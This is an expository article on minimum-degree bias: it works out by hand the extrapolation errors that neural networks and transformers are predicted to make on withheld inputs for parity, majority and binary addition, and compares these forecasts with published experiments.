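# Minimum-degree bias as a predictor of extrapolation errors in parity, majority, addition and multiplication

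## Gaps in training data and the degree of a function

Minimum-degree bias is the tendency of a trained neural network to fill gaps in its training data with the function of lowest polynomial degree that fits the data it has. If a network has this bias, we can work out by hand, before training starts, which wrong answers it will give on the missing inputs.

The smallest case has two inputs, x₀ and x₁, each of which is either +1 or −1. The network has to output their product. Its training data contain three of the four possible combinations and never the one in which both inputs are −1. At least two formulas fit:

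| x₀ | x₁ | In training? | x₀x₁ | x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | +1 | −3 |

The formulas agree on every training example, so more training on these examples cannot distinguish between them. On the missing input they differ by 4. The degree rule predicts that the network will follow the sum and output something near −3. This prediction is odd, since a product of two such numbers is always +1 or −1, but it is useful as a test because few other accounts of what the network has learned would predict −3.

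The problem in this form comes from *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2024) by Emmanuel Abbe, Samy Bengio, Aryo Lotfi and Kevin Rizk, who presented an earlier version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. They proved the minimum-degree bias for some simple models, including certain networks in which only the last layer trains and the inner weights stay random. For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, their evidence is experimental. The degree rule is therefore a hypothesis about what training does, as logic alone doesn't favour the sum over the product.

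### Bits, products and degree

Each bit here is +1 or −1 rather than 1 or 0. With this coding, the parity of n bits is their product, which is +1 when the number of −1s is even and −1 when it is odd. The majority is the value that more than half of the bits have, where n is odd to avoid ties.

Every function of such bits, however irregular, is a weighted sum of products of distinct bits. This sum is the function's Fourier-Walsh expansion. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, build it by brute force. Take one input, say (−1, +1, −1). The expression

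(1 − x₁)/2 · (1 + x₂)/2 · (1 − x₃)/2

equals 1 at that input and 0 at the seven others. Write one such expression for each input, multiply it by the value that the function should have there, and add them all up. For the majority of three bits, the eight expressions collapse to

Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

Each function of n bits can be written as a weighted sum of products of those bits in only one way. There are 2ⁿ inputs and 2ⁿ products, counting the constant 1 as the product of no bits. Weighted sums of these products can give every possible table of 2ⁿ values, so none of the products is redundant.

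The weight on a given product is the average, over all inputs, of the function multiplied by that product. For the majority and x₁x₂x₃, the result of the multiplication is +1 at the two inputs whose bits are all equal and −1 at the other six, so the weight is −1/2, as in the expansion above.

The −3 arises because the average runs over every input, including those left out of training. If v is the output on the missing input in the two-bit case, the weight on x₀x₁ is (1 + 1 + 1 + v)/4, which is zero only when v = −3.

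The degree of a function is the number of bits in the longest product that appears in its expansion. Parity on n bits has degree n, the majority of three bits has degree 3, and x₀ + x₁ − 1 has degree 1. The degree profile carries more detail. It lists the total squared weight at each degree, from the highest degree down, so the majority of three bits has the profile (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0). (O'Donnell and Tan's notes print 1/2 for both nonzero entries, which is a slip: three squares of 1/2 make 3/4.)

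Profiles are ordered like words in a dictionary, by the first entry at which they differ. The product x₀x₁ has the profile (1, 0, 0) and the sum x₀ + x₁ − 1 has (0, 2, 1), so the sum is lower, even though its squared weights add up to 3 and the product's add up to 1. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) gives the rough interpretation that a function with a lower profile uses fewer variables or combines them more simply. Both formulas in the two-bit case use both bits, so the sum's lower profile reflects only a simpler combination.

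### The minimum-degree interpolator

The seen domain is the set of inputs that can occur in training, and the unseen domain is the set of withheld inputs. An interpolator is any function that gives the right output on every seen input. The two-bit case has infinitely many interpolators, one for each value of v. The minimum-degree interpolator is the one with the smallest degree profile.

For functions of bits, exactly one interpolator has the smallest profile. Suppose two different interpolators shared it. Their average would also be right on every seen input. For unequal weights a and b, the square of the average is less than the average of a² and b² by ((a − b)/2)². So at the highest degree where the two functions differ, their average has strictly less squared weight, and above that degree its weights are the same as theirs. The average would therefore have a smaller profile than the smallest,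 which is a contradiction.

In an example from Abbe and colleagues, two bits xᵢ and xⱼ always agree in training, and the target is xᵢ + xⱼ. The functions 2xᵢ and 2xⱼ both fit the training data, each with squared weight 4 at degree 1. Their average, xᵢ + xⱼ, also fits but has squared weight 2, so the minimum-degree bias favors it.

The highest degree alone would not be enough to determine a prediction. Suppose the target is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄ and x₁ is +1 throughout training. Both x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₂ + x₃x₄ fit the data, and both have degree 2. When x₁ is −1, they disagree on every input because the first term is −x₂ in one and +x₂ in the other. The full degree profile, which gives the total squared weight at each degree, distinguishes them. Their weights at degree 2 are 2 and 1 respectively, so x₂ + x₃x₄ is the minimum-degree interpolator.

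We can find the minimum-degree function by hand using an expression that is zero on every seen input. In the opening case, at least one of the two bits is always +1, so (1 − x₀)(1 − x₁) = 0 on the seen inputs. Multiplying out gives x₀x₁ = x₀ + x₁ − 1, so we can replace the product with the sum without changing any training answer. For more complicated gaps, Abbe and colleagues describe a general procedure. They add unknown multiples of such vanishing expressions to the target, then choose the multiples that minimise the squared weight at the top degree, then at the next degree, and so on.

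### Three kinds of gap

**A withheld pattern** is a combination of values on a few bits that never occurs in training, although each value occurs on its own. The opening case is an example. Leaving out one pattern on two bits removes a quarter of all inputs, and leaving out one on three bits removes an eighth. *Pointer Value Retrieval* (2021) includes an early test with digits instead of bits. In its benchmark, part of the input points to a window of digits elsewhere in the input. The sequence 0, 1, …, m never appeared in that window in training, but appeared there in every test input.

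A **frozen bit** has the same value in all training data but varies freely in testing, so training leaves out half of all inputs. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues studied this gap in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022), a year before the conference paper. They called it the "canonical holdout" and hypothesized a low-degree bias there. A lemma in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) shows that the minimum-degree interpolator ignores a frozen bit altogether. If an interpolator did depend on the bit, replacing the bit with its constant value would lower the degree profile without changing the output on any seen input.

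**Limits on length or on the number of minus ones.** Length generalization means answering correctly on inputs longer than any in training. The definitions above don't cover test inputs with more bits, because a function of ten bits has no value on twenty. The version that fits them keeps the number of bits constant and caps the number of minus ones in each training input at some r. For parity this is a reasonable stand-in, since a +1 leaves a product unchanged and only the minus ones affect it. Among any r + 1 bits at least one is then +1, so the product of their terms (1 − xᵢ) is zero on the seen domain, and shorter products can replace every product of r + 1 bits. In an intermediate case, the experimenter pads short training inputs with a constant to reach the test length, and the padded positions become frozen bits.

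In most experiments on bits, the target depends on only a few of the inputs, called the active bits. The other bits vary at random and don't affect the right answer. The total number of inputs is the ambient dimension. The proof for random-weight networks relies on this dimension being large, and Abbe and colleagues found that the minimum-degree bias can weaken or disappear when there are very few inactive bits.

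Arithmetic is more complicated because its inputs are digits rather than bits. According to *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024), the plus-or-minus-one setting is a special case, and networks given digits coded as plain integers may not learn the minimum-degree interpolator.

### Transformers, positions and order

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, here single bits or digits, turns each one into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention computes a score for every pair of positions from their two vectors, then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 for each receiving position. Each position receives the weighted average of the transformed vectors. A small network then processes each position separately.

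Attention alone has no information about the order of tokens. A positional embedding provides it as a vector for each position, which the network combines with the token's vector. Without positional embeddings, a transformer in which every position attends to all the others gives the same output however the input is shuffled. With causal attention, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, which a model needs to generate text from left to right.

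The degree rule ignores position, so its prediction for x₀x₁ with x₀ frozen is the same as for x₁₄x₁₅ with x₁₄ frozen, apart from the names of the bits. The architecture of Abbe and colleagues' main transformers also favours no position over another, because they use bidirectional attention and learned positional embeddings. Causal attention breaks that symmetry, so the rule's predictions can hold for some placements of the bits and fail for others.

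Those transformers also output a single real number and learn by minimising squared error, so they can answer −3. For a model that chooses among ten digits, the forecast has to be a particular wrong digit.

### What a successful forecast has to get right

Almost any theory of neural networks allows for lower accuracy on inputs unlike the training data, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence for the degree rule. The rule also predicts which unseen inputs the network will get wrong, and the direction and size of each error. A successful forecast matches these errors on particular inputs, and should also identify the unseen inputs that the network will get right.

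A four-bit function from the 2022 paper by Abbe and colleagues is a good test of the difference. The bit x₁ acts as a pointer, so the output is x₂x₃ when x₁ is +1 and x₃x₄ when x₁ is −1. If x₂ is fixed at +1 in training, then under the degree rule the network would learn x₃ in place of x₂x₃. In testing, it would get the sign wrong on every input with x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1, and be right on all other inputs.

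Training might instead favour the interpolator with the smallest sum of squared weights. This sum equals the average squared output over all inputs, so the interpolator outputs 0 on every unseen input. Its average squared error is half that of the degree rule, but it spreads the error over all inputs with x₂ = −1, including those on which the degree rule is correct. In the two-bit case, it would output 0, not −3. Both rules predict extrapolation errors, and only the trained model's individual outputs can show which rule it follows.

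Real networks often land somewhere between the forecast and the truth, and the leakage coefficient α measures where. It is the share of the original high-degree term that survives in the learned function. In the two-bit case every interpolator that depends only on the active bits has the form

(1 − α)(x₀ + x₁ − 1) + αx₀x₁,

so the output on the missing input is −3 + 4α. At α = 0 the forecast holds exactly, and at α = 1 the network has learned the true product. A score that checks only the sign of the output would stay at 0% for every α below 3/4.

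In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary transformers on this same gap and measured 100% accuracy on the seen inputs and 0% on the missing pattern, as the degree rule predicts. The average squared error over the test inputs, however, was 1.41. If the four combinations were equally common in testing, an output of exactly −3 on the missing pattern would have produced an average of 4. An error of 1.41, nearly all of it on the missing pattern, suggests typical outputs there of about −1.4 and a leakage of about 0.4. The rule predicted the direction of the error correctly but overstated its size by more than half. In the transformers that Abbe and colleagues trained on the same gap, by contrast, the weight on x₀x₁ was close to zero, as the rule requires.

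## Errors calculated in advance from the degree rule

The forecast of −3 for the two-bit product took three steps, which also work for other sets of missing inputs. The first step is to write an equation that holds on every seen input. The second is to solve it for a high-degree product and substitute the result into the target. The third is to evaluate the new formula on the missing inputs.

A careless substitution can produce an interpolator that has fairly low degree but is not the minimum-degree one. Each case below therefore needs a reason why no further reduction is possible.

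### One missing pattern

Take the parity of k bits, and leave out of training the one pattern in which all k bits are −1. Every seen input then has at least one +1 among these bits, so

(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)···(1 − xₖ) = 0.

For k = 3, multiplying out and solving for the longest product gives

x₁x₂x₃ = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + 1.

On the missing input the right side is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. The right answer is −1.

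The averaging argument from the two-bit case applies to every k. The minimum-degree interpolator has zero weight on x₁x₂···xₖ. Each of the 2ᵏ − 1 seen inputs contributes +1 to the average that defines this weight, so the missing input has to cancel all of them. The forecast there is therefore −(2ᵏ − 1) times the right answer: −3 times for two bits, −7 times for three and −15 times for four. This holds whichever pattern is missing.

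As k grows, a missing pattern on k bits covers fewer inputs, but the predicted average squared error increases. The pattern covers 1/2ᵏ of all inputs, and the predicted error on each of them is 2ᵏ, so the squared error averaged over all inputs is 4ᵏ/2ᵏ = 2ᵏ.

If the target also contains other bits, we replace x₁x₂···xₖ everywhere, including inside longer products. Abbe and colleagues prove that this gives the interpolator with the lowest degree profile. Since x₁² = 1, multiplying (1 − x₁) by x₁ gives −(1 − x₁), so multiplying the vanishing product (1 − x₁)···(1 − xₖ) by one of its own bits changes only its sign. Every other interpolator therefore comes from adding g·(1 − x₁)···(1 − xₖ), where g is a function of the remaining bits. Any nonzero g puts x₁x₂···xₖ back into the formula, multiplied by the longest terms of g. The weights on these products are the only ones of that degree or higher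 that change, so the degree profile goes up.

Their introductory example is a vote. Three voters each cast +1 or −1, and the target is the majority, but in the training data voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1. The equation is again x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. Multiplying it by x₃ gives x₁x₂x₃ = x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₃, and substituting this into (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2 gives

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2.

This formula agrees with the majority on all six seen inputs. When x₁ and x₂ are both −1, it reduces to 2x₃ − 1, which is +1 if voter 3 votes +1 and −3 if voter 3 votes −1. The right answer is −1 in both cases, because the first two votes already form a majority, but the sign of the forecast follows voter 3's vote. The majority function is symmetric in the three voters, and the degree rule predicts that the function learned from these data will not be.

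The predicted errors depend on which pattern is missing as well as on the target. Suppose that voters 1 and 2 can both vote −1, and that only the unanimous vote of three −1s is missing. Using the three-bit equation above, the majority becomes

(2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ − 1)/2,

which is −5 on the missing input. The size is wrong by a factor of five, but anyone who reads off only the sign would count it as correct.

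### A frozen bit

If x₁ is +1 throughout training, the equation is x₁ = 1, so we replace every x₁ with 1. By the lemma in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, no interpolator has a lower degree profile than the result.

The target can be written as x₁P + Q, where P and Q involve only the other bits. On an unseen input x₁ is −1, so the right answer is Q − P. The forecast is Q + P, which differs from the right answer by 2P.

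For parity, Q is zero, and the forecast has the wrong sign on every unseen input. For the majority of three, P is (1 − x₂x₃)/2, which is 1 when voters 2 and 3 disagree and 0 when they agree, so the forecast is wrong on half of the unseen inputs. When voter 1 always votes +1, one more +1 is enough to win, and the minimum-degree interpolator still applies this rule when voter 1 votes −1.

More generally, P is nonzero exactly where flipping x₁ changes the target's output. The share of inputs on which this happens is the bit's influence. For any target whose outputs are +1 and −1, the forecast is wrong on a share of the unseen inputs equal to the influence of the frozen bit. In a 15-bit majority, flipping one bit changes the output only when the other 14 are tied. This is true of C(14, 7)/2¹⁴, or about 21%, of the inputs, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. So the degree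 rule predicts 79% accuracy on the unseen inputs when one bit is frozen. The rule also predicts that all the errors fall on inputs where the other 14 bits are tied. The accuracy score alone doesn't show this pattern, and could suggest that the network has learned most of the majority function.

When several bits are frozen, we substitute all their values at once. For example, suppose the target is 20-bit parity and the last ten positions of every training input contain the padding value +1. The minimum-degree interpolator is then the parity of the first ten bits. On full-length inputs, it is right whenever the last ten bits contain an even number of −1s, which is half the time. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* states more generally that if the target depends on any frozen position in the padded inputs, the minimum-degree interpolator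 can't match it on every full-length input.

A product of bits can also be constant when no single bit is. In one test case from Abbe and colleagues, every training input satisfies x₀x₁x₂ = 1. Each bit still takes both values, and each pair of bits takes all four combinations, but half of the inputs are missing. Multiplying the equation by x₂ gives x₀x₁ = x₂, and in the same way x₁x₂ = x₀ and x₀x₂ = x₁. The target

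x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₀x₂

then becomes x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁. On the unseen inputs x₀x₁x₂ is −1, which reverses all three of these substitutions, so the forecast is exactly the negative of the right answer. When all three bits are −1, for instance, the right answer is 1.25 and the forecast is −1.25.

### A cap on the number of minus ones

Now let the training data contain every input with at most r minus ones, and let the target be the parity of k bits, with k greater than r. To find the forecast, write each bit as 1 + (xᵢ − 1) and multiply everything out. The factor xᵢ − 1 is −2 if the bit is −1 and 0 if it is +1. A product of i such factors is therefore zero unless all i bits are −1, in which case it is (−2)ⁱ. If the input has s minus ones among the k bits, there are C(s, i) such products, so the parity equals

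1 − 2C(s, 1) + 4C(s, 2) − 8C(s, 3) + … + (−2)ᵏC(s, k).

On a seen input, s is at most r, so every term after the one with C(s, r) is zero. Dropping those terms leaves a function of degree r without changing any training answer. For r = 2, the function is 2s² − 4s + 1. The table gives the forecasts for three values of r, with the unseen cases in bold.

| Minus ones, s | Right answer | Forecast, r = 1 | Forecast, r = 2 | Forecast, r = 3 |
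|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | **−3** | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | **−5** | **7** | −1 |
| 4 | +1 | **−7** | **17** | **−15** |
| 5 | −1 | **−9** | **31** | **−49** |

Each forecast is the degree-r polynomial in s that passes through the r + 1 training answers. Newton's interpolation formula gives this polynomial for the alternating sequence +1, −1, +1 and so on.

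The training answers change sign at each step from s = 0 to s = r, so the polynomial has a root in each of the r intervals between them. A polynomial of degree r has at most r roots, so none lies beyond r, and the forecast keeps the sign (−1)ʳ for every larger s. Its sign is wrong at s = r + 1, right at r + 2, and so on in alternation. If an experimenter pools all the unseen inputs and scores only the signs, the accuracy will often be near 50%, much like guessing. Scoring each value of s separately would distinguish the forecast from guessing, since the degree rule predicts either 0% or 100% accuracy at each value.

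Abbe and colleagues prove two general results about this gap in their Theorem 22. The first is that, for any target, exactly one function of degree at most r agrees with it on all inputs that have at most r entries equal to −1. Replacing longer products as above produces such a function. It is unique because the products of at most r bits and the inputs with at most r entries equal to −1 both correspond to the ways of choosing at most r positions, so there are as many unknown weights as training answers. Since each possible set of answers has some choice of weights that fits it, no two choices can fit the same set.

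The second result is that, for the parity of k bits, the average squared error of the minimum-degree interpolator over all inputs is larger than C(k − 1, r)². The proof looks only at the constant term. Parity has none. In the forecast, the constant terms add up to 1 − C(k, 1) + C(k, 2) − … ± C(k, r), which is C(k − 1, r) up to its sign, and the squared difference between two functions is at least the squared difference between their constants. (The last line of the printed proof has r + 1 where the derivation gives r.)

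The bound is loose because it leaves out every other weight. For k = 4 and r = 2, it gives 9. In the table, the four inputs with three minus ones each have an error of 8, and the input with four has an error of 16, so the true average squared error is (4 × 64 + 256)/16 = 32.

These numbers grow very quickly. For 15-bit parity with at most six minus ones in training, the bound is 3003², or about 9 million. The forecast for the input with fifteen minus ones is 242,815, but the right answer is −1. An ordinary network seems unlikely to produce such an output, and the theorem doesn't imply that one will, because it describes the interpolator. For gaps of this size, the sign pattern is therefore a more reasonable test than the exact values.

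For majority, if the same cap keeps the number of −1 bits below half in every training input, the label is always +1. The constant function 1 then fits the data, and no interpolator has a lower degree profile. The degree rule therefore predicts +1 everywhere, which is correct for unseen inputs with a +1 majority and wrong for all others.

Raising the cap doesn't always improve the forecast. With five voters and r = 2, the forecast is the constant +1. With r = 3, the training data include some votes that −1 wins, and the interpolator becomes 1 − 2C(s, 3). It gives −7 for four minus ones and −19 for five, so both signs are right. With r = 4, only the unanimous −1 vote is missing from the training data. The interpolator becomes 1 − 2C(s, 3) + 6C(s, 4), which gives 1 − 20 + 30 = 11 for that vote, so adding the inputs with four minus ones has made the sign wrong. This case is useful for testing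 the degree rule against most accounts of learning, which would lead us to expect that a wider range of training data helps, or at least does no harm.

### Binary addition

In binary addition, each column takes two operand bits, a and b, and a carry c from the column to its right. We code the digit 0 as +1 and the digit 1 as −1. The sum bit is 1 when an odd number of the three inputs are 1, so it is their parity, a·b·c. The outgoing carry is 1 when at least two of the inputs are 1, so it is their majority, Maj(a, b, c).

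Suppose that the network adds four-bit numbers, but both operands in training are always below 8. The leftmost operand bits are then always 0, which means a = b = +1. Substituting these values turns the sum bit of that column into c, the incoming carry, and turns the outgoing carry into Maj(+1, +1, c) = +1, or the digit 0. The columns to the right lose nothing, because their bits vary freely in training. The degree rule therefore predicts that the network will add the two numbers as if their leftmost bits were 0:

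| Sum | Right answer | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 3 | 15 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| 13 + 6 | 19 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| 12 + 12 | 24 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

The answer is too small by 8 for each operand that is 8 or more. Scoring one output bit at a time would miss part of the failure. In 12 + 12, for example, the two leftmost operand bits are equal, so a·b is +1 and the sum bit of their column is correct, but the final carry is wrong.

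A missing pattern gives a different kind of wrong sum. Suppose all the bits vary, but the column for the fours never contains 1 + 1. Since a and b are never both −1, we can replace a·b with a + b − 1. On the missing pattern, the sum bit then becomes −3c instead of c, and the carry becomes 2c − 1 instead of −1. Converted to digits by sign, these values give a sum bit of 1 and no outgoing carry when there is no incoming carry, and a sum bit of 0 and an outgoing carry of 1 when there is one. The column therefore behaves as if 1 + 1 were 1. The forecast is 5 for 5 + 4 and 8 for 7 + 5, each too small by 4.

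### Why a network might follow the rule

Everything so far follows from the definition of the minimum-degree interpolator. The main theoretical reason to think training might lead to that interpolator comes from random-feature models. Such a model computes a large number of fixed features, each an activation function (a simple nonlinear function) applied to a randomly weighted sum of the input bits plus a random constant. The model outputs a weighted sum of these features, and training changes only the output weights. If they start at zero, gradient descent on the squared error ends at the interpolator with the smallest squared weight norm, which is the sum of the squares of the output weights. So we need to know how much squared norm each product of bits requires.

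Long products of input bits need large output weights because each random feature contains very little of them. The random input weights have variance 1/d, where d is the ambient dimension, so each is about 1/√d in size. If the activation is a polynomial, the coefficient of x₁x₂···xₖ in a feature contains the product of the k corresponding input weights, so its square is about 1/dᵏ. A counting argument gives the same limit for other activations. There are about dᵏ products of k bits, all equivalent by symmetry, and the average squared output of a feature is bounded, so each product can account for at most about 1/dᵏ of that average. Abbe and colleagues show that the output weights need a squared norm of at least order dᵏ to represent a product of k bits.

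A rough calculation for the two-bit case shows why the ambient dimension d matters. If we ignore constant factors, the product x₀x₁ has a penalty of d², while x₀ + x₁ − 1 has a penalty of 2d + 1. For d = 15 these are 225 and 31, so the sum has a much lower penalty. For d = 2 they are 4 and 5, so the product's is lower. The interpolator with the lowest penalty is a mixture of the two, with a leakage coefficient of (2d + 1)/(d + 1)². This is 0.56 for d = 2, 0.12 for d = 15 and 0.05 for d = 40. The constants in a real model depend on its activation, so these values are only illustrative, but the leakage shrinks towards zero as inactive bits are added.

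The theorem for random-feature models makes this precise. It assumes, among other things, that the number of features goes to infinity before the input dimension grows, and that the number of active bits stays fixed as the dimension grows. It therefore doesn't cover parity on all 15 bits of a 15-bit input, as in the example with 242,815.

The activation also has to give every product, up to the number of active bits, its full share of about 1/dᵏ. The function (1 + z)ᵏ does this for products of up to k bits. Plain squaring doesn't, because it gives single bits a share as small as that of pairs. A more important exception is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common activation that returns its input when positive and 0 otherwise. With ReLU, products of an odd number of bits, three or more, get about the same share as products with one more bit. Abbe and colleagues tested this on the target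 x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅ with x₀ frozen at +1. The ReLU model replaced the first term with x₁x₂, as the degree rule predicts, but it gave equal weights to x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅. When x₀ is −1, these two cancel and this part of the output is 0, whereas the degree rule predicts a term of full size with the wrong sign. With the activation (1 + z)⁶, the model learned the minimum-degree interpolator for both terms.

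In networks made only of linear layers, the reason is the order in which training fits the parts of the target. The gap here is a frozen bit, which is indistinguishable from a constant during training. The network can fit the constant with the bias of its last layer (a trainable number added to the output) or through the weights attached to the frozen bit. If all the initial weights are small, the last bias changes quickly from the first step. Each of the other weights changes slowly at first, because its change is proportional to the remaining weights, which are small. By the time these weights have grown, the bias has fitted the constant, and almost nothing is left to fit through the frozen bit. Abbe and colleagues prove this for two-layer networks, under a condition on the initial weights, and for deeper networks in which each input has its own chain of weights. They conjecture it for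 deeper fully connected networks.

The guarantee for random-feature models also depends on the inputs being bits. Pushkin and colleagues give a counterexample in which each input takes at least three values, the target is the constant 1, and x₁ is always 1 in training. With the activation (1 + z)², the model converges to (2/5)x₁ + 3/5, although the constant 1 has lower degree.

No such theorem covers transformers. The nearest result, in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, concerns a simplified linear attention model whose attention scores depend only on positions, not on tokens. The trained model does minimise a degree profile, but the profile is built from functions determined by the architecture rather than products of bits. If every position has its own embedding, the model gives zero weight to pairs of positions that both lie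 beyond the training length. If the scores depend only on the distance between two positions, the weights learned on short inputs also apply at later positions, so the model can be correct on longer inputs, provided that the target needs no distance that was absent from training. Even in this simple model, the lowest-degree solution depends on how the architecture represents position, whereas the forecasts in this section all use products of bits.

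## Transformers trained on bits with a pattern withheld

The degree rule is only a hypothesis about transformers, and the direct test is to train some and look at their outputs on the withheld inputs. Abbe and colleagues did this with 15-bit inputs. There are only 2¹⁵ = 32,768 of these, so they could train on every input that wasn't withheld instead of a sample. Errors on the withheld inputs therefore come from withholding them, not from a shortage of other examples. They used a 12-layer encoder-only transformer, in which every position attends to all the others, and repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds.

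Because there are only 32,768 inputs, we can also run the network on all of them and compute every coefficient in the learned function's Fourier-Walsh expansion exactly. We can then compare the network with the minimum-degree interpolator term by term.

Theory still lags behind these experiments. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a generalization bound for transformers that learn functions with few terms, mostly of low degree. The bound assumes an idealized learner that finds flat solutions, in which small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. PAC-Bayes bounds like this one normally concern new inputs from the same distribution as the training data, so they don't determine the output on a pattern that never occurs in training.

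### The targets and their forecasts

Two of the three main targets appeared in earlier sections. One is the product x₀x₁, with the pattern (−1, −1) withheld from training. The other is the weighted sum x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₀x₂, with x₀x₁x₂ = 1 throughout training. The remaining bits are inactive in both.

The third target uses all 15 bits. It is the cyclic sum

x₀x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁₃x₁₄x₀ + x₁₄x₀x₁,

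and the training data leave out every input in which x₀, x₁ and x₂ are all −1. The degree rule replaces the first product with the degree-2 expression for a missing three-bit pattern and leaves the other 14 products alone. The interpolator still has degree 3, but the squared weight at that degree falls from 15 to 14. In other words, the rule predicts that the network will learn 14 of the 15 products correctly and get one wrong, although they differ only in position.

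The table also includes the three-voter majority, a fourth task from the same work.

| Target | Withheld inputs | Minimum-degree interpolator | Forecast squared error on withheld inputs | Averaged over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀x₁ | x₀ = x₁ = −1 | x₀ + x₁ − 1 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Three pairs | x₀x₁x₂ = −1 | x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁ | 19.25 | 9.6 |
| Cyclic sum | x₀ = x₁ = x₂ = −1 | first product replaced | 64 | 8.0 |
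| Majority of three | x₀ = x₁ = −1 | (x₀ + x₁ + 2x₂ − x₀x₂ − x₁x₂)/2 | 4 | 1.0 |

For the three pairs, the forecast is the negative of the right answer, so the error is twice the right answer. The mean squared error is 4 × (1² + 1.25² + 1.5²) = 19.25. For the cyclic sum, the replaced product should be −1 but is 7 in the forecast, so the output is 8 too high on every withheld input, whatever the other 12 bits are.

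### What the transformers learned

On the three main targets, the weights that Abbe and colleagues measured ended close to those of the minimum-degree interpolator. The cyclic sum gives the best numerical check. The predicted squared error is 64 on one eighth of the inputs, or 8.0 on average over all inputs, and the measured error was 8.14 ± 0.9. The measured figure must also be an average over all inputs, because it would have been near 64 on the withheld inputs alone.

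The size of the error matters because a less specific failure would have produced a smaller one. On the withheld inputs, the right answers have an average square of 15. A network that output 0 on all of them, as the interpolator with the smallest sum of squared weights does, would have an average error of 15/8, or about 1.9. The transformers' error was more than four times as large, and about the size that the degree rule predicts.

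### Turning leakage into outputs

If the learned function mixes the minimum-degree interpolator and the target as in the two-bit case, a leakage of α multiplies the forecast error on every input by 1 − α, and the average squared error by (1 − α)². We can reverse this to estimate the leakage from a published error:

α = 1 − √(measured error / forecast error).

For the cyclic sum, the measured error of 8.14 ± 0.9 corresponds to a leakage between about −0.06 and 0.05, where a negative value means that the network overshot the forecast. This estimate assumes that all the error comes from such a mixture, but some may come from the network fitting the seen inputs imperfectly.

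The effect of a given amount of leakage on the output depends on the gap. For two-bit parity, x₀x₁, with x₀ frozen at +1, the mixture is (1 − α)x₁ + αx₀x₁, which becomes (1 − 2α)x₁ when x₀ is −1. This is 1 − 2α times the forecast, so its sign becomes correct once α exceeds 1/2. When the pattern (−1, −1) is missing instead, α must exceed 3/4.

Both thresholds follow from one formula. For the parity of k bits with one pattern on all k bits missing, the output on that pattern is the right answer multiplied by 2ᵏα − (2ᵏ − 1). The frozen bit behaves like a one-bit pattern. The table gives this multiplier, where 1 means the output is exactly right and a negative number means it has the wrong sign.

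| Leakage α | Frozen bit | Two-bit pattern | Three-bit pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −3 | −7 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −2 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a leakage of 0.6, scoring only signs would give 100% accuracy for the frozen bit and 0% for the two-bit pattern, even though the two networks are equally far from the degree rule.

### Where leakage appears

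Leakage isn't always small. Abbe and colleagues found leaky solutions in multilayer perceptrons (plain networks of fully connected layers) and in mean-field networks, where the output is an average over a very large number of neurons, scaled so that the inner weights still change substantially during training. The guarantee for random-feature models requires those inner weights to stay fixed, so it doesn't apply here. In their experiments, larger learning rates, which make each training step larger, also led to leaky solutions. The degree rule doesn't include the learning rate, so it can't predict how leakage will differ between two runs that use different rates on the same data.

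The clearest exceptions among transformers came from a network with causal attention and no positional embeddings, where two placements of the bits gave leakages of 0.55 and 0.47. The other values were mostly near zero. For a frozen bit, these two leakages mean outputs of 0.10 and −0.06 times the right answer. The rule that minimises the sum of squared weights splits the weight evenly between x₁ and x₀x₁ and so predicts an output of zero, which is closer to these two results than the prediction from minimum-degree bias.

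The likely reason is how such a network identifies a bit. Without positional embeddings, it can work out positions only from the causal restriction, which lets the first position attend to one token, the second to two, and so on. Picking out a particular bit this way may be about as hard as picking out a product, which would remove the advantage of low degree. This is speculative, but it fits the fact that the exceptions depended on placement.

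### The frozen-bit study of 2022

In earlier experiments, published in 2022, Abbe and colleagues tested the frozen-bit forecast on more varied targets, using a pointer task with 11 bits. The first three bits select a position among the other eight, and the output is the majority of the three-bit window that starts there. Windows that would run past the end are cut short. They trained the network with one of the eight data bits frozen at +1, then tested it on all inputs. They repeated this for each data bit, with 40 runs per bit.

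The degree rule predicts an error for each frozen bit, because the function it selects is wrong on a share of the unseen inputs equal to the bit's influence. Each wrong answer is off by 2, and half of all inputs are unseen, so half of the squared error averaged over all inputs should equal the influence. The first data bit lies in only one window and most of the others lie in three, so the predicted error varies from bit to bit. The errors of the transformer and the multilayer perceptron closely followed these predictions.

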